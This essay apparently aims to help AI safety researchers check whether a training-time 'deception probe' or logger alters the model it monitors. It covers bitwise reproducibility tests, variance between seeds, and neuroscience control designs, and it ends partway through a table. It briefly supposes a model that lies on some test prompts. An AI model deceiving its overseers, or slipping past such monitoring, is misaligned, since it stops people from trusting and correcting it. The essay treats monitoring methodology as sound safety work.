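- A special print operator shows activations during the forward pass, and can limit its output to chosen GPUs.
- A marker called `@leaf_function` lets a custom logging function run without the compiler looking inside it. The function can write to a file, compute a norm or hash a tensor, and a companion hook can do the same for gradients.
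- `debug_grad_log` prints the size of selected gradients with one line of code.
- `install_debug_prints` adds logging to every layer of a model.

The deception probe would probably use the second of these to save its activations. The tools prevent graph breaks, but PyTorch does not guarantee that they keep results bitwise identical. Logging a value makes it an extra output, and the compiler may fuse the surrounding operations differently to produce it. PyTorch's examples don't show whether this happens, because they use the `aot_eager` setting, which captures the graph but does not generate fused kernels.

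The team should also set `fullgraph=True`, which makes the program stop with an error at any graph break. Without it, training continues even if a new hook splits the graph. The program may already contain breaks before any monitoring is added. *GraphMend* (2025) rewrites code to remove breaks caused by dynamic control flow and Python input and output calls, and it eliminated the breaks in six of the eight Hugging Face models tested.

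### The bitwise identity test

The direct way to check whether the logger changed the arithmetic is to run the same training steps with and without it and compare the weights bit for bit. Engineers already use this test for other changes. PyTorch reports that a new way of dividing models across GPUs in its training library TorchTitan gives results bit-identical to the old one's. In *PyTorch: a reference language* (2026), Yang suggests a bitwise test as a simple way to check an optimised program against a clearer reference version.

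For the deception probe, the team would proceed as follows:

1. Fix the seeds, the starting checkpoint, the order of the data, the software versions and the hardware.
2. Turn on deterministic kernels, and keep the same compilation settings as the real run.
3. Run the program twice without the logger and confirm that the weights match at every step.
4. Run it again with the logger, and compare hashes of the weights after each step. A hash is a short number computed from all the stored digits.
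5. If the hashes differ, find the first operation whose output differs.

Keeping the hardware constant includes dividing the model across it in the same way. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, split the same model's matrices across one, two, four or eight GPUs. The outputs differed every time, and one model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than four percentage points. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) warns that results may also differ between software releases and platforms, even with identical seeds.

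Deterministic kernels are necessary because GPU threads can add their results to a shared total in a different order each time. A deterministic kernel keeps that order the same. PyTorch lists FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, as deterministic in the forward pass but not, by default, in the backward pass, which computes gradients. The command `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` switches the backward pass to a deterministic version.

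The compiler is another source of variation because it may time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, and a small timing difference can change which version it keeps. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* points out that such versions do the same mathematics but may not produce the same bits. The team should therefore save the compiler's choices from one run and reuse them in the others. It should not simplify the test by turning compilation off, since that would remove the mechanism it wants to test.

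The two unmonitored runs in step 3 show whether all this has worked. In the forum thread *Inconsistent Results with torch.compile on Identical Environments and GPUs*, a developer reports that an image model produced identical pictures on different machines until compilation was turned on. If the developer had added a logger at the same time, they could easily have blamed it for the differences.

PyTorch's *torch.hash_tensor* can miss changes to the weights because it combines all the elements with XOR, which cancels pairs of equal values. If two weights swap values, or two equal weights both change to the same new value, the hash stays the same. This hash is fast enough for a first check at every step, but a cryptographic hash of the raw bytes, such as SHA-256, is safer for the final comparison. The team should hash the optimiser's averages too, because a difference there may not reach the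 weights until later.

To find where two runs diverge, the team can use the tool that Pawakapan and Yu describe in *DebugMode*. It records each operation with a number summarising its inputs and outputs, so the first mismatch between the two logs shows where to look. The tool is a prototype and could itself affect the run, so the team should check that the difference persists with DebugMode on.

A team using reinforcement learning needs to check generation separately, since one changed digit can change a sampled word and all the text after it. The team can save a set of answers and feed the same ones to both training runs, then test the generation program with and without the logger.

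### What the test costs and what a mismatch means

The test needs three short runs. A graph break normally affects the first step, so a few hundred steps may be enough, provided they include everything the logger does, which might mean saving a checkpoint, writing a full buffer to disk, or processing an input length that makes PyTorch recompile the model. Hashing takes little time by comparison. An 8-billion-parameter model with two-byte weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which a GPU with 3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth can read in about 5 milliseconds.

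Deterministic arithmetic is slower. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* cites a slowdown of about 20% in matrix multiplication for kernels that also keep results independent of batch size, though its own method brought 19 of 27 kernels to within 10% of normal speed. vLLM's fully matched reinforcement learning run was 2.4 times slower than the unmatched one. Such a slowdown is easier to accept for a test of a few hundred steps than for a whole run. But if the real run then uses faster, nondeterministic kernels, it is a slightly different program from the one tested, and the logger could still affect the kernels that the test left out.

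If every hash matches, the logger did not change the weights during those steps. If the optimiser's averages, the random generator's state and everything else the program stores also match at the end, the two runs will stay identical as long as the logger does nothing new. The result applies only to that configuration, so the team should repeat the test after changing the compiler, the hardware or the position of a hook.

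If the two unmonitored runs agree but the monitored run differs, adding the logger changed this run's digits, but this doesn't show that logging shifts the distribution of models. Where the first difference appears gives the team some idea of how serious it is. In ordinary supervised training, a change in the last digit of a sum may have little more effect than a new seed. A rounding step that moved in only one of the two reinforcement learning programs is more concerning, especially if it is in the RoPE calculation. In both cases the team should first try moving the hook or using a logging tool that keeps the graph whole, because removing a mismatch usually takes much less work than training enough models to learn whether it matters.

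## Why a difference between two runs proves little

If the bitwise test finds a mismatch that the team can't remove, the team can finish both runs and compare the models. But once two runs differ in a single digit, they usually end as noticeably different models. Suppose the model trained with the deception probe lies on 12% of test prompts and the model trained without it lies on 9%. Two runs with no monitor might show a gap just as large, so this result doesn't establish that the probe caused the difference.

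### One changed bit

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen measured how much each source of randomness in training contributes to differences between finished models. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The sources included the starting weights, the order of the data, random crops and flips of the pictures, and rounding differences in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of GPU routines. For each source, they trained 100 models with the other sources held fixed.

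The source of randomness made almost no difference to how much the runs varied. Accuracy averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation between 0.21 and 0.26 percentage points for every source and combination tested. Any two models disagreed on about 10.7% of the test pictures. In one check, cuDNN's rounding changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%, yet it produced about as much variation as drawing new starting weights.

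Summers and Dinneen then changed one weight in the first layer by one bit, the smallest change that 32-bit arithmetic allows. In one pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 points after the first pass through the data, 2.33 points after the second and 10.42 points after the third, but the two models finished at 90.0% and 90.12%. Across 100 models with one-bit changes, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points and the disagreement between pairs was 10.6%, nearly the same as when every source varied at once.

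Training amplifies any change to the weights, so the size of the original change hardly matters. The exception was a linear model, where changing a single bit altered no test predictions. Adding one hidden layer brought the variability back.

A typical pair of models disagreed on about 1,070 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. But with a standard deviation of 0.26 points, their accuracies would differ by only about 0.3 points on average, or 30 pictures, because most of the disagreements cancel out. If the team counts how many answers changed between its monitored and unmonitored models, it will find many even if the probe has no systematic effect.

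### Disturbing a run partway through

Many monitors go on after training has started. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how the effect of a small disturbance depends on when it happens. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a starting network, which may be random or already trained on another task.
2. Train it to a chosen point.
3. Make two copies and add a small amount of noise to the weights of one.
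4. Train both copies to the end with the same data order and the same random numbers.
5. Measure how far apart they finish.

Only the noise from step 3 can make the copies differ at the end. In ordinary training the random numbers also differ, so the copies should on average end at least as far apart.

Kwok and colleagues used four measures of divergence. The simplest is the distance between the two sets of weights. The second is the loss barrier, which they find by blending the two networks' weights in varying proportions and recording how far the blend's loss rises above the weighted average of the two original losses. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and an even blend has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is at least 1.4. A barrier near zero suggests that both networks are in the same low-loss region, or "basin". The third measure is the barrier after matching up the neurons, since a network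 can compute the same function with its neurons in a different order. The fourth, Angular CKA, compares the two networks' activations on the same inputs.

In a small image classifier, changing one weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. Matching up the neurons did not remove it, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions. The same disturbances had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large disturbances, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier. A longer learning-rate warm-up and larger batches made training more stable, while Adam made it less stable.

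Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, but the task mattered. A classifier pre-trained on 100 classes of picture and then fine-tuned (trained further) on ten was more stable than one trained in the opposite order. More pre-training didn't always improve stability. Among versions of BERT, an older language model, the one with the most pre-training had the largest barriers on two of five tasks. OLMo, a more recent language model, could also become less stable with more pre-training when fine-tuned on school mathematics.

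### How quickly does training settle down?

The two studies seem to disagree about how fast sensitivity falls. Summers and Dinneen trained their models identically for the first 10% of training (50 of 500 passes through the data), then let the randomness vary. Final accuracy still varied nearly as much as when the randomness varied from the start, and this variability fell only gradually as they introduced the randomness later. Kwok and colleagues, however, saw a sharp drop within the first 0.5% of training.

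Much of the gap between the two studies' results probably comes from their methods. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights once and then kept everything else equal, while Summers and Dinneen let new differences enter until the end of training. The studies also measured different outcomes, and two networks can settle in the same basin but still give different answers to some inputs. Kwok and colleagues found that networks with no barrier between them still had measurably different activations.

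Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, provide some support for the first explanation. They copied a 1.5-billion-parameter language model partway through training, then either disturbed the copy's state once or trained it on different data from then on. In one comparison, different data changed the model's top choice of next token in 8.7% of cases, while the one-time disturbances changed it in at most 1.9%.

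Most training-time monitors that disturb a run, such as a logger that moves a rounding step, do so repeatedly. The slower decline that Summers and Dinneen found is probably the better guide for these monitors.

A model's sensitivity to small disturbances may not fall steadily during training. Liu and colleagues trained a 77-million-parameter language model for 5,000 steps and disturbed copies of it at ten points along the way. A weight disturbance of size 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000 changed 35.7% of the model's top choices after another 200 steps. It also changed 28 of 200 answers on a test of physical common sense, although accuracy stayed at 56.0%. The same disturbance at step 4,000 changed none of those answers. In two other runs with different seeds, the researchers selected sensitive checkpoints at steps 1,500 and 3,500.

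Disturbing Adam's running averages had about as much effect as disturbing the weights, so a monitor that changes only those averages can also alter the course of a run. The learning rate seems to explain much of why the effect depended on when the disturbance happened. Across the ten checkpoints, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with how far the copies' updates later diverged, but all ten came from one run, and nearby checkpoints are not independent.

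### How much language models vary between seeds

Language-model pre-training is less repeatable than average scores can suggest. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but individual answers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If answers are spread evenly over four options, two models with that κ choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training.

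Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used some of the same runs to measure how similar the models' predictions were during training. The models first grew more alike as they learned how common each word is, then diverged sharply as they began to use context. Larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smallest never did. The loss fell throughout, so it did not reveal the divergence. Predictions for rare words varied most between seeds, so a safety test that depends on unusual wording could be much noisier than the average loss.

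The source of randomness seems to matter little, as with image classifiers. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied, with five 300-million-parameter models in each group.

Sometimes a run succeeds or fails because of its seed. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs that differed only in seed diverged, meaning their loss rose and stayed high. If half of all runs diverge, a monitored run and an unmonitored one will have opposite outcomes half the time, even if the monitor does nothing. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models of the same size may also solve a task reliably or fail it completely, depending on the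 seed.

Starting from a pre-trained model doesn't guarantee consistent results between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and spent weeks trying to explain small differences in accuracy between versions. They built five more training datasets before repeating one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider range than any effect the researchers had been studying. The models ignored the requested format in 10%, 41% and 3% of answers. But all three reasoned in Greek, the main purpose of the training, so results can vary widely between runs on one measure and little on another.

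Reinforcement learning results can vary even more, as the admission rates measured by Feng and colleagues showed. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model 16 times on arithmetic problems with rewards assigned at random. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points, but it reached 80% in one run. An investigator who had used a monitor only in that run might have credited the monitor with the improvement.

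Other reinforcement learning setups vary much less between runs. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, puts the standard deviation between seeds at about 5 percentage points. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models trained to write code, and half a point or less for 32-billion-parameter models, though with only three seeds per setting. These estimates differ by a factor of ten, so a team can't safely use a noise estimate from another project.

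### Comparing groups of runs

Bitwise identical runs settle the question for that configuration. If the runs differ, the gap between the two scores has two parts:

D = δ + (e₁ − e₀)

Here δ is the monitor's average effect, and e₁ and e₀ are the effects of chance on each run's score. If the standard deviation between runs is σ and the two runs are independent, the noise in D has a standard deviation of √2 · σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a σ of 4.4 points, which gives 6.2 points for D. If the noise is roughly normal, the two scores would differ by more than 6.2 points in about a third of comparisons even if the monitor had no effect. If the monitor lowered the score by 5 points on average, it would still appear to raise it about a fifth of the time. Two similar scores therefore don't show that a monitor is harmless.

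Using the same seed for both runs does not solve this, because even a tiny difference between them can grow large. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit at the start of training separates two models almost as much as changing every source of randomness.

Testing two runs on more questions doesn't show whether their difference would recur with other seeds, because it only measures the same two models more precisely. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a measure of behavioural dependence in models trained by reinforcement learning. Three runs with the same reward but different seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant within its own run, but the sign changed with the seed.

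The team therefore needs several runs with the monitor and several without. With *n* runs in each group, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to σ · √(2/n). If σ is 4.4 points, ten runs per group reduce it to about 2 points, from 6.2 with one run per group. Repeated runs also let the team check whether the monitor changes the spread of outcomes or the number of failed runs. How many runs the team needs depends on the measure and the smallest effect it cares about.

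A few runs can be enough to detect a large, consistent effect. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a 3-billion-parameter model performs better if it is first trained on artificial data. Over three seeds, models without this extra training averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks, and the extra training added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. But on a grammar test, its effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so three seeds were not enough to show whether it helped or hurt.

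### Attaching a monitor late

If the team attaches its probe at a late checkpoint, the monitored and unmonitored runs share everything before that point. Their differences have fewer steps to grow, and the learning rate is often lower by then. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose last 10% of training was run three times on separate data. The average benchmark scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, although scores on one common-sense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. Ten branches from the 90% point use about as much compute as one full run.

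Attaching the probe to a finished pre-trained model often has the same advantage, but the advantage can disappear on some tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 in accuracy, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, over five fine-tuning runs on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Results can also vary more between runs from a later checkpoint than from an earlier one. Mao and colleagues gave the same answers and the same random rewards to a checkpoint from slightly earlier in training, and none of its 16 runs finished above 9.5%, while the later checkpoint produced the run that reached 80%.

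The team should therefore measure the noise from the point where it attaches the monitor. Complete training runs vary more than branches from a late checkpoint, so comparing a late-attached probe against complete runs may lead the team to dismiss a real effect as noise. If the probe was present from the start, the team may blame it for ordinary differences by using late branches as the baseline. The control runs should start from the same checkpoint as the monitored run, including the optimiser's stored averages, and continue for the same number of steps with the same sources of randomness left free to vary.

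Runs branched from one checkpoint also inherit the same model's tendencies, so even fifty of them could measure the probe's effect on that model precisely and still provide little evidence about its effect on others. If the team plans to use the probe on other pre-trained models, it needs to include several of them in the comparison.

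## How neuroscience detects instruments that disturb the brain

The team can compare groups of monitored and unmonitored runs to learn whether adding its deception probe changed the models, but not which part of the addition was responsible. The cause might have been the learning signal, the hook, or the smaller batches used to fit the probe in memory. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they put an instrument into a living brain. To watch or control neurons, they may fill them with a foreign protein, shine a laser on them or push an electrode between them, and each of these can alter the activity they want to study. To find out which part is responsible, they usually repeat the procedure with one part missing.

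### Calcium indicators

When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it. GCaMP is a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, so researchers can watch the activity of thousands of neurons at once under a microscope. They either breed mice whose neurons make the protein or inject a virus that carries its gene.

The protein takes up calcium that the neuron also needs for other jobs, such as signalling to its neighbours and switching genes on. In *Aberrant Cortical Activity in Multiple GCaMP6-Expressing Transgenic Mouse Lines*, Steinmetz, Buetfering and colleagues (2017) describe large, brief waves of activity in some of these mice, similar to the spikes between seizures in epilepsy. The events came roughly every 2 to 10 seconds. Each event produced more than 1 millivolt on an electrode, while the spikes of single neurons stayed below 0.75 millivolts, and brightened the image by more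 than 10%. Imaging revealed the events in 63 of 175 mice across four laboratories. In the worst-affected lines, 30 of 32 mice imaged across a whole hemisphere had them. Full seizures occurred in at least 13 of the 91 mice with high-risk genes and in none of the 92 others.

Laboratories could easily have missed these events. The affected mice learned and performed tasks about as well as the others. The events seldom appeared in the visual cortex, which many groups image, and a slow microscope with a small field of view can blur them out.

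The cause was harder to find than the events because the mice also carried helper genes that can be toxic, and some strains are more prone to seizures than others. A comparison with ordinary mice could not have separated these explanations, but Steinmetz and colleagues had two better comparisons. One used a line of mice in which some had inherited a deletion that spread the indicator from a single layer of cells to most of the cortex. Mice with and without the deletion had the same helper genes and genetic background, but all four with it had the events and none of the 11 without it did.

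For the second comparison, the researchers gave mice doxycycline from birth until seven weeks of age. The drug blocked production of the indicator without changing any genes. After they stopped the drug, the indicator rose to its usual adult level within three to four weeks. None of the treated mice developed events in the imaged area, compared with three of five untreated mice. Two treated mice still had seizures, so the absence of events in that area did not mean the whole brain was healthy. But the result suggests that the same amount of indicator does more harm if it is present while the brain is developing.

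Teng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Expression of GCaMP6s in the dentate gyrus induces tonic–clonic seizures*, compared versions of the indicator by injecting viruses carrying them into the dentate gyrus, part of a brain region important for memory, in groups of four adult mice. GCaMP6s, the slow version, caused repeated seizures. One mouse given the fast version, GCaMP6f, had one seizure. A third group received the same type of virus carrying GFP, a protein that glows but does not bind calcium, and had no seizures in 12 weeks. The GFP mice had the same surgery and infection, and their neurons also made a foreign protein, so those steps alone do not explain the seizures.

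The dose also mattered. When Teng and colleagues diluted the GCaMP6s virus fifty-fold, they recorded only one seizure in the whole group. Most seizures began after the sixth week and had stopped in the surviving mice after the eighth, so a laboratory that checked its animals only in week four or week ten would probably have judged the indicator safe.

GCaMP6f can be disruptive or nearly harmless, depending on how it is used. The mice with the most events in Steinmetz and colleagues' study carried it throughout the cortex and from early in life.

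### Changed activity or a distorted reading?

*Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch et al., 2021) compared two large surveys of the mouse visual cortex, one made by imaging the indicator GCaMP6f and the other with electrodes, which detect each spike directly. More neurons responded to pictures in the electrode survey, but those that responded in the imaging survey were more selective about which pictures. The difference gave another reason to suspect the indicator, which had either changed the neurons or given a distorted view of them.

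To separate these, the researchers used electrodes to record from 17 ordinary mice and 19 mice that carried the indicator. Because both groups were measured with the same device, any difference had to come from the mice. The firing rates were similar. In mice with the indicator in many excitatory neurons, slightly more of the spikes came in bursts, but neither this nor any other difference was large enough to explain the gap between the surveys.

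This is good evidence about those surveys but weaker evidence about GCaMP6f in general. Two of the four mouse lines had the indicator only in sparse inhibitory cells, and the other two used genetic drivers, Cux2 and Slc17a7, with which Steinmetz and colleagues had seen few events. All the recordings compared came from visual areas, where the events tend not to appear.

Siegle and colleagues then tested the other explanation. They used a mathematical model of the indicator to calculate what imaging would have shown for the spikes the electrodes recorded. The indicator responds far more strongly to four spikes in a burst than to four spread over two seconds, so the simulated images made neurons look choosier. The gap in choosiness between the surveys shrank from 0.41 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Most of the difference in choosiness therefore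 came from how imaging measures spikes, not from a change in the brain. The simulation did not close the gap in how many neurons responded.

### Light that acts without its target

Optogenetics lets researchers control chosen neurons with light. They give the neurons a gene for an opsin, a light-sensitive protein that moves charged particles across the cell's membrane, and then shine light into the brain, usually through an implanted optical fibre. Some opsins make neurons fire and others silence them.

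Allen, Singer and Boyden (2015) write in *Principles of designing interpretable optogenetic behavior experiments* that light at commonly used powers also warms tissue by a fraction of a degree or more. Warming makes some kinds of neuron more active. Light can also create false signals on electrodes or distract the animal. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend giving the same light to control animals whose neurons lack a working opsin, because any reaction in those animals must have another cause.

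Stieve, Smith and Krook-Magnuson (2023), in *LINCs Are Vulnerable to Epileptic Insult and Fail to Provide Seizure Control*, show how much can depend on this control. They tested whether activating a rare type of inhibitory neuron would shorten seizures in epileptic mice. A computer detected each seizure as it began and switched on the light for a randomly chosen half of them. In mice with the opsin, seizures were 11.3% shorter when the light was on than when it was off. This difference of about 2 seconds was highly significant (p = 0.0002), and without the control it would have looked like a small success for the treatment.

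But the researchers had given the same surgery, virus and light to littermates that lacked a gene needed to make the opsin. Those mice's seizures were also about 2 seconds shorter with light, a drop of 8.9%. The opsin can account for only the remaining 2.4 percentage points. Given the standard errors, its true effect could be anywhere from about −3 to +8 points, so the experiment rules out a strong effect but can't distinguish a weak one from none. The epileptic mice had also lost most of the target neurons, averaging 33 against 110 in healthy mice.

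In *Effects of Optogenetic Suppression of Cortical Input on Primate Thalamic Neuronal Activity*, Suzuki, Inoue and colleagues (2021) used an opsin to weaken signals from the cortex to the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, while monkeys made timed eye movements for juice. Two other monkeys received the light but not the virus that delivers the opsin gene. In these controls, 18% of neurons changed their firing in a general way unrelated to the task, close to the 21% in monkeys with the opsin.

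The opsin also had its own effects. It changed firing at particular moments or for particular eye movements in 49% of neurons. In the control monkeys, 18% of neurons showed such changes, no more than expected by chance. Effects of the light began within 70 to 230 milliseconds in monkeys with the opsin, but only after 820 to 890 milliseconds in the controls, as expected if the tissue had to warm up first. In the controls, 54 of the 61 significant changes were increases in firing, whereas increases and decreases were equally common with the opsin. The light did not alter either group's eye movements, so measuring only behaviour would have missed both the opsin's effect and the heating.

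These controls differ in how much of the instrument they remove. Suzuki and colleagues' control monkeys had no virus, whereas Stieve and colleagues' mice had the virus but made no opsin. Allen and colleagues suggest a virus that makes a fluorescent protein instead of an opsin. This also reproduces some of the burden of making a foreign protein, although the fluorescent protein floats inside the cell while an opsin sits in its membrane. They also suggest a mutated opsin that folds and travels normally but doesn't respond to light. A control that is closer to the real instrument leaves fewer possible explanations for any difference between the two.

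### A safe limit that depended on the test

Albers, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2019), in *Functional MRI Readouts From BOLD and Diffusion Measurements*, tried to find out how much light is too much. Functional MRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, but its signal also depends on temperature. The researchers shone light into the brains of rats with no opsin and looked for false signals near the fibre:

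| Mean light intensity (mW/mm²) | Rats with a false signal | Average drop in signal |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 0 of 4 | None detected |
| 29 | 1 of 5 | 1.6% |
| 39 | 4 of 5 | 2.1% |
| 78 | 5 of 5 | 2.2% |
| 195 | 4 of 4 | 4.7% |

The intensities are averages over time. A laser of 217 mW/mm² that flashes for 10 milliseconds nine times a second is on 9% of the time, so its mean intensity is 19.5 mW/mm².

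On this evidence 19.5 mW/mm² looked safe, and the researchers kept to it in their optogenetic experiments. But their test counted a point in the image only if its change was statistically significant. When they averaged the signal around the fibre without that requirement, they found a drop of 0.4% even at 19.5 mW/mm². A straight line fitted through the results for all intensities gives a drop of about 0.25% at that level, so the exact size is uncertain. Albers and colleagues concluded that light at ordinary intensities may still mask part of the brain's real response. Heating probably had some effect below 19.5 mW/mm² too, but one too small for their first test to detect.

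They also repeated the strongest stimulation in dead rats to remove neural activity and blood flow while keeping the tissue, the light and the scanner. Similar false signals appeared, and in the standard type of scan they were about two-thirds as large as in living rats, so much of the effect was physical.

### Implants and sham operations

Electrodes don't require adding foreign proteins to the brain, but inserting them damages tissue. *Microelectrode implantation in motor cortex causes fine motor deficit* (Goss-Varley, Dona and colleagues, 2017) compared 17 healthy rats that had electrodes implanted in the part of the brain that controls movement with 10 rats that had no surgery. For 16 weeks the rats crossed a horizontal ladder, which takes careful footwork. In the worst week, the implanted rats took on average 527% longer to cross than they had before surgery. The rats without implants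 were slower in the first week of tests, then returned to their usual times.

In a test of general movement around an open box, however, the groups differed only in the first week, so a laboratory that relied on that test would have missed the injury.

The implants always went into the left side of the brain, which controls the right paws. Implanted rats slipped more often than control rats with the right front paw (0.54 times a week, against 0.32), but not significantly more with the left. Anxiety or general ill health probably don't explain this, since they would likely have affected both paws. The result doesn't show whether the electrode or the operation did the harm, because the control rats had neither.

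The usual way to separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of the surgery used to deliver it is a sham operation, which repeats the procedure without the step being tested. In *A subcortical circuit linking the cerebellum to the basal ganglia*, researchers destroyed a small area in the brains of young zebra finches by passing a current through an electrode for 30 seconds. Sham birds of the same age had the same surgery, with the electrode in the same place, but no current. Any difference between the groups is therefore an effect of the current or the damage it did. Any harm from inserting the electrode occurs in both groups, so measuring it requires a third group that has no surgery.

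With all three groups, researchers can split the total effect in two:

full − none = (full − sham) + (sham − none)

The first bracket is the effect of the active ingredient, and the second is the effect of everything around it. Stieve and colleagues' results fit the same pattern if we count unlit seizures as "none" and light without an opsin as the sham, which gives 11.3 = 2.4 + 8.9. The split assumes that the surrounding procedure has the same effect with and without the active ingredient. If heat made neurons respond differently to the opsin, for example, the first bracket would include that interaction.

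Some implants cause no noticeable deficit. *The effects of chronic intracortical microstimulation on neural tissue* reports that primates with long-term electrodes in an area that processes touch were unimpaired on a fine motor task, even after repeated electrical stimulation. The paper notes that its tests may have missed subtle problems. The species, brain area and task all differ from those in the study by Goss-Varley and colleagues, so the two results don't contradict each other.

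### Sudden and lasting disruption

Neuroscientists often find out what a brain area does by disabling it, either for minutes with a drug or light, or permanently by destroying it. In experiments on rats and songbirds, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found that sudden disruption had very different effects from permanent damage to the same areas. They published the results in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, and Williams reported on them at the time in *Complications of Brain Manipulations*.

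*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* explains the songbird result. Suddenly silencing one brain area impaired the bird's behaviour because the loss of input disrupted activity in a second area downstream. After permanent damage to the first area, the downstream area gradually readjusted and the behaviour recovered, so the impairment from silencing did not show that the behaviour depended on the first area.

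Lasting damage can mislead in the opposite way, by hiding what a brain area does. The brain has two areas that can each trigger quick eye movements. *Methods matter*, a guide to these techniques, notes that animals recover quickly if they lose either one but have lasting trouble if they lose both. A researcher who studied only the permanent loss of one area might conclude that it has no role in these movements, when in fact the other has taken over.

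A sudden disruption can therefore make an area look more important than it is, and a permanent one can make it look less important. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015), Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, said the disagreement did not surprise him, because the brain changes over several timescales and one manipulation may reveal only part of what is happening. Researchers can learn more by following the animal over time. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on hearing, finds that performance often continues to change long after an area is silenced, and that the worst deficits tend to come early. The same caution applies when a team trains a model with a steering hook and then abruptly switches the hook off.

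### Learning and performance

An animal that fails a test may not have learned, or it may have learned and be unable to show it. The Transmitter's *Learning or performance?* describes a classic experiment that distinguished the two. About thirty years ago, Richard Thompson and colleagues trained rabbits to blink at a tone that came just before a puff of air to the eye. They suspected the memory was stored in one of two brain areas, the interpositus nucleus or the red nucleus. When the researchers silenced either area with a drug during training, the rabbits didn't blink at the tone, although they still blinked at the puff. The rabbits' behaviour during training therefore made the two areas look equally necessary for learning.

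Thompson's group then stopped the drug and continued the training. Rabbits whose interpositus nucleus had been silent started from scratch. Those whose red nucleus had been silent blinked on the first trial and performed as well as rabbits trained without the drug. They had learned normally while on the drug without showing it. So the red nucleus was necessary for performing the response but not for learning it.

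The claim that the memory is stored in the interpositus nucleus is more contested. *The Role of Cerebellar Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability, Synaptic Plasticity, and Perineuronal Nets* describes studies in which damage to this nucleus changed the timing and size of the blink but did not abolish it. That dispute doesn't affect the finding about the red nucleus, which is the relevant one for instruments because it shows that an intervention can completely suppress a behaviour while the animal goes on learning it.

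Removing the intervention before the test can also mislead researchers. The Transmitter describes rats that learned to fear a sound while a drug silenced part of the thalamus. When they were tested the next day without the drug, they seemed to have forgotten. When the researchers silenced the same area again, the memory returned in full. The rats had stored the memory but could recall it only in the state in which they had learned it.

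To tell these cases apart, researchers need to vary training and testing separately:

| | Tested without the drug | Tested with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without the drug** | Ordinary learning | Effect of the drug on performance |
| **Trained with the drug** | What the animal can show once the drug is gone | What it can show in the state it trained in |

A deficit in the bottom left cell could come from poor learning or from a mismatch between training and testing. If performance recovers in the bottom right, as it did in the rats, the animal had learned. The equivalent test for a model trained with a steering hook is to run it both with and without the hook.

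### An animal that learns to use the instrument

The side effects described so far came from chemistry, heat or injury. The brain can also learn from a signal that an instrument delivers. In *Amplified cortical neural responses as animals learn to use novel activity patterns*, Akitake, Douglas and colleagues (2022) first taught mice to release a lever when they saw a small image. They then added optogenetic stimulation of the visual cortex at the same moment as the image, and gradually faded the image out until the mice relied on the stimulation alone.

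The mice became much better at detecting this artificial signal. One animal's threshold fell from 0.38 to 0.0002 milliwatts over about 90 sessions. When the researchers moved the light to another spot in the visual cortex, the mice did not respond, so they weren't simply noticing the light.

In four mice, the researchers also imaged the neurons during the early sessions. As the detection threshold fell by 62%, the response to a fixed amount of stimulation grew to about 1.7 times its original size. Responses did not grow in control mice given mock training sessions with the same injections, imaging, stimulation and rewards, so the growth probably wasn't a side effect of repeated stimulation or of the virus producing more opsin over time. Responses grew only when the animals had to use the stimulation, which makes learning the most likely explanation, although the control doesn't separate learning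 from the extra attention that a real task demands.

### What each control isolates

| Control | Keeps | Removes | Leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
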